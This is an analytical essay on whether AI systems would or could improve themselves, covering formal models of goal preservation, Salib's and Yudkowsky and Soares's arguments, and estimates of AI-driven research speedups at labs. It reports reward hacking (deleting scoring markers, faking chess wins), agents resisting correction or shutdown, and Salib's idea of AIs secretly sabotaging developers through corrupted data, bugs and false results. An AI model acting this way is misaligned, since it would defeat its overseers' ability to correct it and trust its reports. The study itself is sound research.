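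The agent's owner has to estimate L, Z and the change on successful tasks from a limited number of tests. Cai and colleagues propose a rule under which the owner subtracts the possible errors before approving any change. With an error of up to 0.01 in each estimate, the guaranteed gain in the example shrinks from 0.02 to about 0.003. If every adopted change passes this rule, the guaranteed gains add up over the sequence with high probability, which depends on the quality of the tests.

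The rule also has a ceiling. Because it treats the whole of δ as a possible loss, it can't approve any change once the agent's average reward reaches

1 − (1 − Z)δ − ε

where ε combines the errors of measurement. With a failure rate of 5%, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, the ceiling is about 0.93. An agent with an average reward of 0.95 is already above it. Better versions of that agent may exist, and the search may even find one, but this rule could not tell that it was safe to adopt. Cai and colleagues describe a second rule that measures the losses each candidate actually causes. It can approve some changes above the first ceiling, but it needs more evidence about each one.

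That evidence costs more as the agent improves, because the remaining gains get smaller. Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many test tasks. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost per task, going from 60 tasks to 240 would raise the cost of testing one candidate from about $350 to $1,400. A search for more capability can therefore slow down even while good changes remain, because they become harder to recognise.

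An agent can also run out of good changes to test. If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a change that meets the standard, ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one, and 80 attempts have a 98% chance. But the 5% may change, since each adopted change alters the agent that makes the next attempt. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which the first update is a real improvement, but the resulting agent can never again produce a change that meets the standard. An agent that maximises its capability at the deadline would have to accept a smaller improvement now if that kept better ones possible later. The searches described here mostly don't consider later improvements, though the Huxley-Gödel Machine partly does by judging agents on their descendants.

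The guarantees hold only if the test tasks resemble what users will ask for, which 60 benchmark problems may not. They also don't show that a higher reward means a better system. If a change raises the reward by deleting the markers that the scoring code depends on, the proof that the reward has gone up will still be correct, and the rule will approve the change.

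## Could the risk of changing its own goals stop a system from improving itself?

An agent that becomes more capable but then pursues a different goal may do less for its original goal than if it had never improved. The case for self-improvement as a means to other goals, like the earlier examples of investing and working, assumes that the final goal survives the change, at least roughly.

The agent that can raise its output from 100 units to 108 by building a tool first might alter its goal in doing so. If this happens with probability p, and everything the agent does afterwards is worthless by its present goal, its expected output is (1 − p) × 108. That falls below 100 once p exceeds 8/108, or about 7.4%. If the altered agent would also destroy 100 units of value, the limit drops to about 3.8%. Larger gains can justify much larger risks. The agent whose compounding gains raised its output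 from 100 to 1,092 should accept any risk up to about 91%, if its work after the change would be worthless but not destructive.

This calculation assumes that the agent judges its future self by its present goal. Designers could easily build an agent that judges its future self differently.

### Three ways to judge a future self

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that chooses, at every step, both an ordinary action and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. The agent can make any such modification at any time. Real systems are more limited, but if an agent with unlimited opportunities to modify itself makes only harmless changes, having fewer opportunities shouldn't make it more dangerous.

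In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. The designer wants the agent to ignore the bug and play good chess. Whether it does depends on which utility function it uses to score later moves and which policy it expects to choose those moves.

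Suppose the agent earns an average reward of 0.6 per move while it is trying to win, and would earn 0.05 if it no longer preferred any move over another. With a discount rate γ of 0.9, a steady reward of x per move is worth x/(1 − 0.9), or 10x.

| Agent | Scores later moves with | Expects later moves to come from | Value if it ignores the bug | Value if it uses the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present policy or its later one | 6 | 10 |
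| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have then | 6 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug. Everitt and colleagues prove that no plan can be worth more to such an agent than setting its utility to 1 forever, whatever its original goal was. After that, it may choose any moves. In the worst case, it acts only to survive and keep its utility at 1, and it could be hard to shut down.

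The ignorant agent predicts that it will keep playing as it does now, so it rates both options equally. It has no incentive to change itself but may do so by accident. A Mars rover of this kind might drive into a rock and damage its own computer, because it doesn't consider how the damage would affect its later decisions.

Only the realistic agent recognizes that its future self would play badly and that this matters. Everitt and colleagues prove that if this agent's first policy is the best available according to its original utility function, every later policy it adopts will also choose the best actions according to that function. Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one best policy makes no modifications. The newer theorem rules out harmful changes, rather than only showing that they are avoidable, because it covers all the best policies, including those that choose arbitrarily between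 equally good options.

The theorem doesn't forbid self-improvement. In this model, utility doesn't depend on modifications themselves, so the agent loses nothing by making a change that saves computing time without altering its behaviour. But the agent already starts with the best possible policy, so it can't learn to make better decisions. The model also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do, which Everitt and colleagues name as the next assumption to relax. If the agent has to guess, the 7.4% calculation applies again.

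The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chessboard program so that it reports wins that never happened. That would change the evidence but not the utility function, so an agent can preserve its goal perfectly and still cheat on a test. The coding agent that deleted the markers its scoring code relied on did something closer to this kind of tampering than to changing its goal.

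Goal preservation has disadvantages for the agent's designers, too. If they made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant it to learn its goal gradually, it may modify itself to stop learning and keep the goal it started with. Because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run, it may also remove its tendency to explore and then never discover that its beliefs about the world are wrong.

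### Trusting a successor by proof

An agent that can't foresee exactly what a change will do could test the new version, but tests leave some risk, which accumulates over many changes. A system that makes 1,000 changes, each with a 0.1% chance of altering its goal, has a 63% chance of altering it at least once. A proof that a change preserves the goal would remove the risk, if the agent could find one.

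In *Vingean Reflection*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. The agent can't work out in advance what such a version will do, because if it could, it would already be as intelligent. MIRI's 2015 announcement of the work, *New report*, calls this the Vingean principle. So the agent has to reason about its successor in general terms, for instance by proving that the successor follows a safe rule.

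Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system but finds proofs much faster. The agent reasons as follows:

1. It can't list the successor's future actions, so it can't check them one at a time.
2. It can read the successor's code and prove that the successor will act only when T proves the action safe.
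3. To conclude that those actions really will be safe, it needs the further step that whatever T proves safe is safe.
4. It has to prove that step in T as well, and T can't supply it.

The last point follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement S, if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T already proves S. So T can prove that its own proofs of S are reliable only when it already proves S. This doesn't help the agent, which wanted a successor in order to get results it didn't yet have.

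To see why in a simple case, let S be "1 = 2". If T could prove "if T proves that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2", it could combine this with its proof that 1 isn't 2 to prove that it never proves 1 = 2, which amounts to proving that T is consistent. Kurt Gödel had shown that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequence for self-modifying agents in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle. According to *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, they showed that an agent can trust only reasoners whose formal system is strictly weaker than its own. An agent given an extra axiom stating that T is reliable could approve a successor that uses plain T, but that successor couldn't approve another like itself. An agent that started with ten such axioms, each stating that the system below it is reliable, could approve a line of ten successors,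 each with one axiom fewer than its predecessor. The successors might search for proofs faster and faster while the set of statements they could prove shrank.

The same problem arises for an agent that never modifies itself, because it has to rely on conclusions it will reach tomorrow. The Gödel machine probably faces this problem too if it tries to replace its proof search with a faster one that uses the same axioms, but it could still make rewrites whose benefits it can prove directly.

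The obstacle blocks only one way of being certain. A system could still improve itself, and its goal wouldn't necessarily change if it did. MIRI acknowledges that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defends the work by arguing that proof was the best available formal model of reasoning about a successor in the abstract.

Agents that reason with probabilities face less of an obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to them. The paper then sketches proofs that certain agents that maximise expected utility would not want to modify themselves. These agents use updateless decision theory, which roughly means they do whatever they would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation they were in.

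The simplest of these proofs covers an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. If rewards depend only on the agent's behaviour, and not on how it thinks, a plan that includes self-modification can never do better than one that produces the same behaviour without it. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent decides everything at the start, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict.

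A more realistic agent chooses one response at a time, and its choices can work against each other. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory in between, though it knows which occasion it is facing. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and a mixture earns nothing. If the agent thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that its other choice is green, red is the better bet. It may then end up with only $5, so it would do better to modify itself to always press green. To prove that the agent won't modify itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that such coordination problems don't arise. They concede that the agent's trust in itself therefore rests more on this assumption than on its reasoning.

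These agents also have little room to improve themselves because, like those in Turner's model, they already make the best choice. The proofs give conditions under which an agent has no reason to change how it makes decisions, but they don't estimate the chance that a useful upgrade changes the agent's goal.

### Keeping the goal but losing the ability to learn

A change can also damage the agent without altering its goal. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study an agent that learns to sort examples into two classes and can modify the way it learns. They ask when the agent keeps a standard guarantee from learning theory. Under this guarantee, a learner given enough examples will very probably find a rule that does almost as well on new examples as the best rule available to it, whatever process produces the examples.

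The guarantee depends on the size of the learner's repertoire of rules. If the repertoire contains a rule to fit any pattern of labels, a perfect fit to past examples is no evidence that the chosen rule will fit future ones. Learning theorists measure this flexibility with the VC dimension, the largest number of points for which the repertoire contains a rule for each possible labelling.

In one of their examples, the learner sorts numbers between −1 and 1 according to the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 adjustable coefficients, and the VC dimension of these rules is also d + 1. With polynomials of degree 19, the learner can label 20 training examples correctly even if coin tosses decided the labels. It would then be right about half the time on new examples.

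Suppose the agent can now raise the degree by one whenever this increases its utility. A higher degree never makes the fit to its examples worse, because the larger repertoire contains the smaller one. If utility depends on that fit, each step can look like an improvement until the agent can fit anything and no longer learns. Changing how the agent searches for good coefficients doesn't have this effect, because the repertoire stays the same.

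Wang and colleagues prove that the agent keeps the guarantee if and only if the full set of rules it could reach by modifying itself has bounded capacity. Checking each version separately isn't enough, because a learner with only one possible rule can't overfit, but an agent free to switch between all such learners can fit any data.

To stay within the bound, they propose that the agent adopt a change only if it passes two tests. The new version must beat the old one by a set margin on separate validation data, and its capacity must stay under a cap that depends on the number of training examples. An agent that applied only the first test could keep increasing its capacity as long as each increase happened to score well.

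The theorem assumes that all examples come independently from one fixed source, which won't be true of an agent whose improvements lead people to give it different work. It also concerns a guarantee that must hold for every possible source of data. Large neural networks can often memorise random labels yet predict new data well, so an agent that loses the guarantee hasn't necessarily lost the ability to learn. Still, in the main comparison with ELITE, the Darwin Gödel Machine improved only on the tasks used for selection, which looks rather like the failure Wang and colleagues describe.

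This danger wouldn't deter the agent in their model. It approves a change once it has proved that the change raises its utility *immediately*, so it ignores what it will be unable to learn later. An agent that considered this would have a reason to limit its own growth, even if it were certain of keeping its goal.

### Salib's case that AIs would decline

Salib argues that an AI able to improve itself would usually have good reason not to, and that the reason is the one people have for worrying about AI more capable than themselves. When he writes that an AI would "fear" something, he means only that it would act as if it did. He makes three claims:

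1. Such an AI has reason to fear more capable systems, including improved versions of itself.
2. It will probably recognise the danger before it knows how to remove it, and will therefore avoid improving itself.
3. If AIs individually want to avoid self-improvement, they can cooperate to resist it.

To support the first claim, he imagines an AI that makes paperclips and builds a more capable successor. Copying its objective function into the successor may not help, because the function might give each system credit only for the clips it makes itself. The first AI would then have created a stronger rival for the same metal.

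The two systems could instead share an objective function that credits them jointly. But training doesn't reliably produce a system that pursues its objective function. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Chests outnumbered keys during training. In a new setting with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

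In the same way, the first paperclip AI might have learned to care about bending metal because bending earned it rewards. Its successor might discover that casting clips in a mould is faster and learn to care about casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI, which values bending, would regard it as a failure and a threat. The first AI couldn't just write its real goal into the successor either, because that goal is spread across billions of weights that nobody, including the AI, can interpret. Salib concludes that aligning a successor with itself would be about as hard for an AI as aligning AI with human goals is for people.

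The second claim depends on the order in which three abilities appear: improving oneself, recognising the risk, and aligning an improved system. The six possible orders lead to four patterns of behaviour.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to people, before allowing for likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves at first, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
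| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without a pause | High |
| Recognise first, the others in either order | Waits until it can both improve and align | Low |
| Align first, the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects abilities to appear in order of difficulty. To recognise the risk, an AI has to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it needs that knowledge plus expertise in machine learning. Alignment seems harder still, because there appear to be many more ways to build a capable system than to build one that is also aligned. People fit this pattern. Most can follow the argument for the risk, a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

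He thinks the dangerous orders are unlikely, and that most of them would be likely only in a world that was safer for other reasons. For example, if alignment were easier than improving AI, people could expect to solve it soon, since they already know how to improve AI.

He therefore predicts that once AIs reach roughly human ability, they will understand the danger but be unable to remove it, so progress will stall for a time, "at least if AIs have their way". People would then have a chance to solve alignment first. The condition makes the prediction hard to test. Steady progress in laboratories doesn't refute it, because the people in charge there decide whether to continue.

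The 7.4% calculation exposes a weakness in the argument from ordering. Salib mostly treats alignment as a problem that an AI has either solved or not, but an agent considering one change needs only the risk from that change to be low enough. Retraining the whole network might carry a 30% risk of altering its goal, while writing a new script for reproducing billing errors might carry almost none. An agent that reasoned carefully would then refuse the retraining and write the script. If many such modest changes are available, its progress might slow without stopping.

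A system may also understand a risk without acting on it. Salib points out that GPT-4 could explain the argument, including the version about AIs and their successors. This is evidence that it had the relevant knowledge, but not that it would turn down an upgrade in the middle of a task.

Salib knew of only one earlier academic paper that formally examined whether AIs would have an incentive to improve themselves. In that paper, *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans used economic models to argue that they might not. According to Salib, the models depend on two strong assumptions. One is that an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower systems that specialise in accumulating power. The other is that it can't solve the alignment problem. Under these assumptions, an AI would have reason to refuse, because it would be creating something that is better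 than it at gaining power and that it couldn't control.

Salib considers both assumptions highly debatable. An AI might retrain itself or edit its own code without building a separate specialist, and it might eventually learn to align its successors. His own argument allows for both possibilities, but its conclusion is weaker, since it holds only that AIs would wait until they had solved alignment. He also has to defend a view about whether AIs will be able to improve themselves before they can solve alignment.

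### Improvements that leave the goal alone

An agent might avoid the risk of changing its goal by running on faster hardware, since its weights, and so presumably its goal, would stay the same. Salib accepts that this is fairly low-risk, but says it might require something as conspicuous as building a semiconductor factory, which people could notice and stop. He adds that a great increase in speed could itself produce new priorities, much as a human mind running thousands of times faster would find it difficult to deal with a slow world. Neither objection seems strong against modest gains. An agent can rent ten times as much computing power without building anything, and it's hard to see why finishing a proof in six minutes instead of an hour would change its priorities.

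An exact copy also has the same weights, but Salib argues that copying can still be risky, because large groups often behave in ways that none of their members intended and because a goal may refer to the agent that holds it. An agent that wants the billing software to be free of errors gains from having ten copies, but if it wants to be the one that fixes the errors, those copies are competitors. Salib expects the second kind of goal to be the default, because training normally rewards a system for what it does itself. That is possible, but developers can also reward a group of agents for a joint result, and the keys-and-chests experiment shows that a system may not learn exactly what the reward describes.

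Simple goals should also be easier to pass on. If an agent's goal were an explicit utility function of a few lines, it could copy those lines into its successor and check that they were still there. The goals of current language-model agents are only partly explicit. Any successor can read their instructions, but how it interprets them depends on its weights. Changing the scaffold while keeping the weights and instructions is probably less risky than retraining, though scaffold changes can also alter behaviour, as with the agent that saved a workaround as a reusable skill. Salib's argument is strongest when a system's goals are learned and unreadable and the improvement involves further training.

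### Refusing when others don't

Even if careful agents refuse to improve, careless ones may replace them. Suppose five upgrades are available, and each raises output by 8% but has a 10% chance of altering the agent's goal. Careful agents refuse them because 10% is above their limit of 7.4%. Among 100 agents that accept all five, about 59 will still have their original goal, and each of those will produce 47% more than before. Together, these 59 produce about 87 units, while 100 careful agents would produce 100. But each of the 59 outperforms every careful agent, so a search that keeps the top performers will keep agents that took the risk. It will also keep some of the other 41 if they happen to score well on the test with their new goals.

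Salib takes this kind of arms race seriously and responds to it with his third claim. AIs might cooperate better than people do, because they could show each other their code, or predict one another because they are copies. There might also be very few AIs at first, and a single AI would not need to coordinate with others. He also notes that the situation may be less bleak than a standard arms race. If every AI would prefer that none of them improved, that outcome may be stable once they reach it. This depends on each AI being confident that the others will not improve themselves. As laboratories build more systems able to improve themselves, that confidence becomes harder to justify, and Salib concedes that cooperation could then break down.

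Developers may also order the improvement, since they make that decision for most present systems. Salib expects people to keep building more capable AI whatever existing systems would prefer. An AI could then prevent the improvement only by interfering, which he suggests it might do by, for example, corrupting research data, adding bugs to code or producing false results. He sees a possible benefit in this, since it might keep people from building something that destroys them. But the AI would be secretly sabotaging its developers, and if it were willing to do that to prevent an upgrade, it would presumably do it to prevent a correction too. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent resists both because either could leave it with a future self that pursues something else.

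### Yudkowsky and Soares on fixing flaws

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a different view in *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think AIs able to improve themselves "probably will", because being smarter helps with nearly anything one might want. In their view, today's systems can't freely do this because they understand their own weights no better than people understand their own neurons. A later system might learn to edit its weights or design a successor that is much easier to understand.

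Yudkowsky and Soares expect a self-improving AI to correct whatever it regards as a flaw, which may not be what its developers regard as one. A serial killer who becomes cleverer and more disciplined doesn't necessarily become kinder, and an AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably doesn't care about learning to. They are therefore not reassured by the idea that a sufficiently intelligent AI would reform itself.

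Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a kind of system that the formal models leave out. Everitt and colleagues' agent has a single utility function to protect, whereas this AI has a mixture of strange drives that sometimes conflict, and it has to settle the conflicts somehow as it reflects on itself. Even if its developers had given it some partly humane goals, it might decide on balance that it preferred others, and undo the developers' work in an afternoon. An AI with something like human curiosity might replace that curiosity with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth. A system like this could change some of its goals on purpose, and the prospect of doing so wouldn't deter it from improving itself.

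They doubt that present AIs already prefer to be different. In the summer of 2025 they asked the free version of ChatGPT how it would like to change, and it said it would like to remember past conversations better and understand emotion better. They give this answer almost no weight, since language models will also say that they are hungry.

Yudkowsky and Soares, like Salib, expect an AI to judge its successors by its own standards. Salib thinks an AI of roughly human ability would stop at that level because it couldn't yet guarantee what a successor would want. Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly concerned with later systems that understand themselves well enough to choose, and Salib agrees that an AI that had solved alignment for itself would go on improving. Their remaining disagreement is about whether AIs would spend a long time able to build a better system but unable to control what it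 wants, and whether people would wait for them during that time.

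## How much do laboratories invest in AI that improves AI, and what does it return?

For now, the people who run the laboratories decide whether progress pauses, rather than cautious AIs like Salib's. Much of that decision is about how to use computation, since the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions, train a stronger model or test whether a model is safe. The agent in the invest-then-work model divided a fixed number of hours between work and self-improvement. A laboratory faces a similar choice, but its supply of chips grows every year and its rivals are making the same choice.

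### Customers, capability and safety

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that gives a share i of its computation to customers, x to capability research and s to safety research, so that

i + x + s = 1

Capability F then rises at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the laboratory's total computation, and φ(F) is the productivity of research when models of capability F help with it. Gan's numerical scenario sets the elasticity ε to 1/2, so doubling the speed of research takes four times as much research computation, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

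The scenario begins when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months. By the end, better models make research ten times as fast as at the start, using the same amount of computation. The assumed split of computation is 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.

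The model can show how much a different division would matter. Gan assumes that total computation doubles every six months, and with that growth the equation gives these finishing times:

| Share for capability research | Source of the change | Months to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 points moved to other uses | 19.3 |
| 50% | – | 18.0 |
| 55% | All safety research dropped | 17.5 |
| 60% | 10 points taken from customers | 17.0 |
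| 95% | All customers dropped | 14.6 |

A laboratory that stopped serving customers would finish only about three and a half months early, partly because of the square root and partly because its computation would soon grow anyway. A laboratory that starts a year late reaches each milestone a year late, but it has four times as many chips, so it can follow the original path with an eighth of its computation instead of half.

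Laboratories publish little about how they divide their computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the public figures, including an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that final training runs took only 10% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. By that estimate, the other 90% went to experiments and to training that didn't directly affect a public product. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) instead relies on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computation as on training that year, which would make research about 25% of the two combined. The two sources may have defined research and training differently, but the gap is wide enough to show that outsiders know little about the actual split. Neither figure includes computation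 used to serve customers or separates safety research from other research.

The most recent figure comes from OpenAI, which reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have been 1% or less at the beginning of the year, but it could now be, for example, 2% or 60%. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much any laboratory spends on running models for research. The other inputs are growing too. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories rose two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year.

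### When progress would sustain itself

An owner deciding whether to spend ten hours building a tool only has to compare those hours with the time the tool will save. A laboratory also has to consider that a better model can speed up work on the next one. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this effect is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers, the training computation and all other outside inputs stay fixed.

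Their model measures progress in training methods by algorithmic efficiency, A. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the computation, A doubles. A affects the discovery of further improvements in two ways. First, existing methods make new ones easier or harder to find, and usually harder, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. Second, better methods produce more capable models, which help to find better methods. The strength of each loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the loops add up to more than one:

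(effect of A on discovery) + (effect of A on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

Suppose a 1% improvement in methods (A) directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.4%. It also raises capability by 0.8%, and each 1% of capability adds 0.5% to the rate of discovery, which makes another 0.4%. Researchers then add to methods 0.8% faster, which is less than the 1% by which methods have improved, so the percentage growth rate falls. If each 1% of capability added 1% to the rate of discovery instead, the total would be 1.2%, and the growth rate would rise with each improvement. This illustrates Yudkowsky's point that an explosion needs gains large enough to keep the process going.

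An AI that can do all the research by itself therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion, because ideas may become harder to find faster than the AI improves. An acceleration can also be temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process came to need no computation, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, than in the broader skills that matter for the economy.

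A more capable model also earns more revenue, which the laboratory can spend on chips and data to develop the next one. Using computation to serve customers therefore helps fund later research, although most of the money laboratories spend still comes from outside investors.

### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

To put numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. The calculation follows the loop around:

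1. Methods that are 1% better raise the score by about 0.065 points. This comes from the historical relation between training computation and ECI.
2. Each point raises research productivity by some percentage, which is the unknown.
3. Research effort that is 1% greater eventually makes methods about 1% better. This assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year.

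The loop returns as much as it started with if one point raises research productivity by about 15%, because 0.065 × 15% is about 1%. So Anthropic would have reached this threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual return. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough but seem to be strengthening.

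The fourfold gain is the weakest part of this estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues call it very likely an overestimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would make AI as useful to Anthropic as letting every technical employee, without AI, do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The paper calls a gain that large very unlikely. If the true gain were twofold, the return would be only about 4% per point.

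In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculates that the increase still implies that each researcher's output more than doubled. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

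These doubts mostly suggest that 9% is too high, but the recent return could be much higher than the average over all 16 points. Suppose the first eight points raised productivity by 20% and the last eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain. The recent return would then be about 16% per point, just above the threshold, even though the average would still be 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising.

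The threshold itself is uncertain too. They take a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 study, but the other estimates they list differ widely. For the first stage of training, one study finds a gain of only 1.5-fold a year in small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier, while another estimate for the whole process is tenfold. Leaving out the small-model figure, and keeping everything else in the calculation the same, the threshold changes as follows:

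| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the tenfold figure, a return of 9% would already be enough. Other errors would raise the threshold. Research effort has probably grown faster than threefold since laboratories began running so many coding agents, in which case each unit of effort has achieved less than the calculation assumes. Some better methods may help only when a laboratory also trains larger models, so with training computation fixed they would raise capability less than the historical relation suggests. The September result therefore seems more useful as a guide to what laboratories should measure than as evidence that they are safely below the threshold.

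### Can AI labour replace experiments?

An AI system that proposes a new training method usually has to test it on chips. If thousands of these systems shared the same chips, they might have to wait for one another's experiments to finish, or they might choose better experiments, run smaller ones and learn more from each result.

Economists describe these possibilities with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plentiful labour can largely make up for scarce computation. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the result. At σ = 0, extra labour achieves nothing without extra computation.

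Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the past choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If computation and researchers are good substitutes, laboratories should have responded by using much more computation per employee. Their estimate of σ from this approach is 2.58.

A test of a new method may have to be nearly as large as the AI models it is meant for, so the second version of the model replaces total research computation with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run. As the leading AI models grow, each experiment takes more computation, so cheaper chips don't necessarily mean more experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

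The two results lead to opposite forecasts. If research labour and computation have equal weight, ten times as much labour with the same computation raises research effort about 4.6-fold at σ = 2.58 but adds nothing at σ = 0. For the second case, Whitfill and Wu show that software alone could produce an explosion only if new ideas became easier to find as methods improved. They find this condition fairly implausible, and it would produce an explosion even with a constant number of human researchers.

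The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each laboratory in each year covered. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and some of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. The most serious problem is that Whitfill and Wu take the ratio of research to training computation from the press report about OpenAI and apply it to every laboratory in every year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. If experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024, the ratio they used was far off for that year.

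Their data also end before AI agents did much research. In 2020 an engineer's salary bought one person's judgment, while the same money may now buy thousands of AI attempts at a problem, of lower average quality. Those attempts could replace computation better or worse than people did.

Some research needs few large experiments. In one of Anthropic's recurring tests, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed by April 2026. AI labour is well suited to this kind of work because the code is quick to check. It would be much less suited to developing a new architecture whose advantages appear only in a very large model.

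### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The September estimate relied on what laboratories had chosen to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also draws on internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models for the work.

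METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval doesn't include uncertainty about how to do the analysis, and different choices give results from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its progress, which would make the later acceleration look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the lower figure a weaker reason to doubt the higher one.

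Part of the result comes from unreleased models, so outsiders who see only released models can't check that part. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7 and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This covers only well-specified tasks, which Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, explain are tasks that a program or a language model can grade, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

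AI's share of the acceleration is harder to measure. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. If the pace rose only to 1.4, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3.

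Employees' estimates are far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. Taken literally, a doubling would put Anthropic above the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about five ECI points higher than the earlier one. But these were informal Slack polls, and METR regards them as very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

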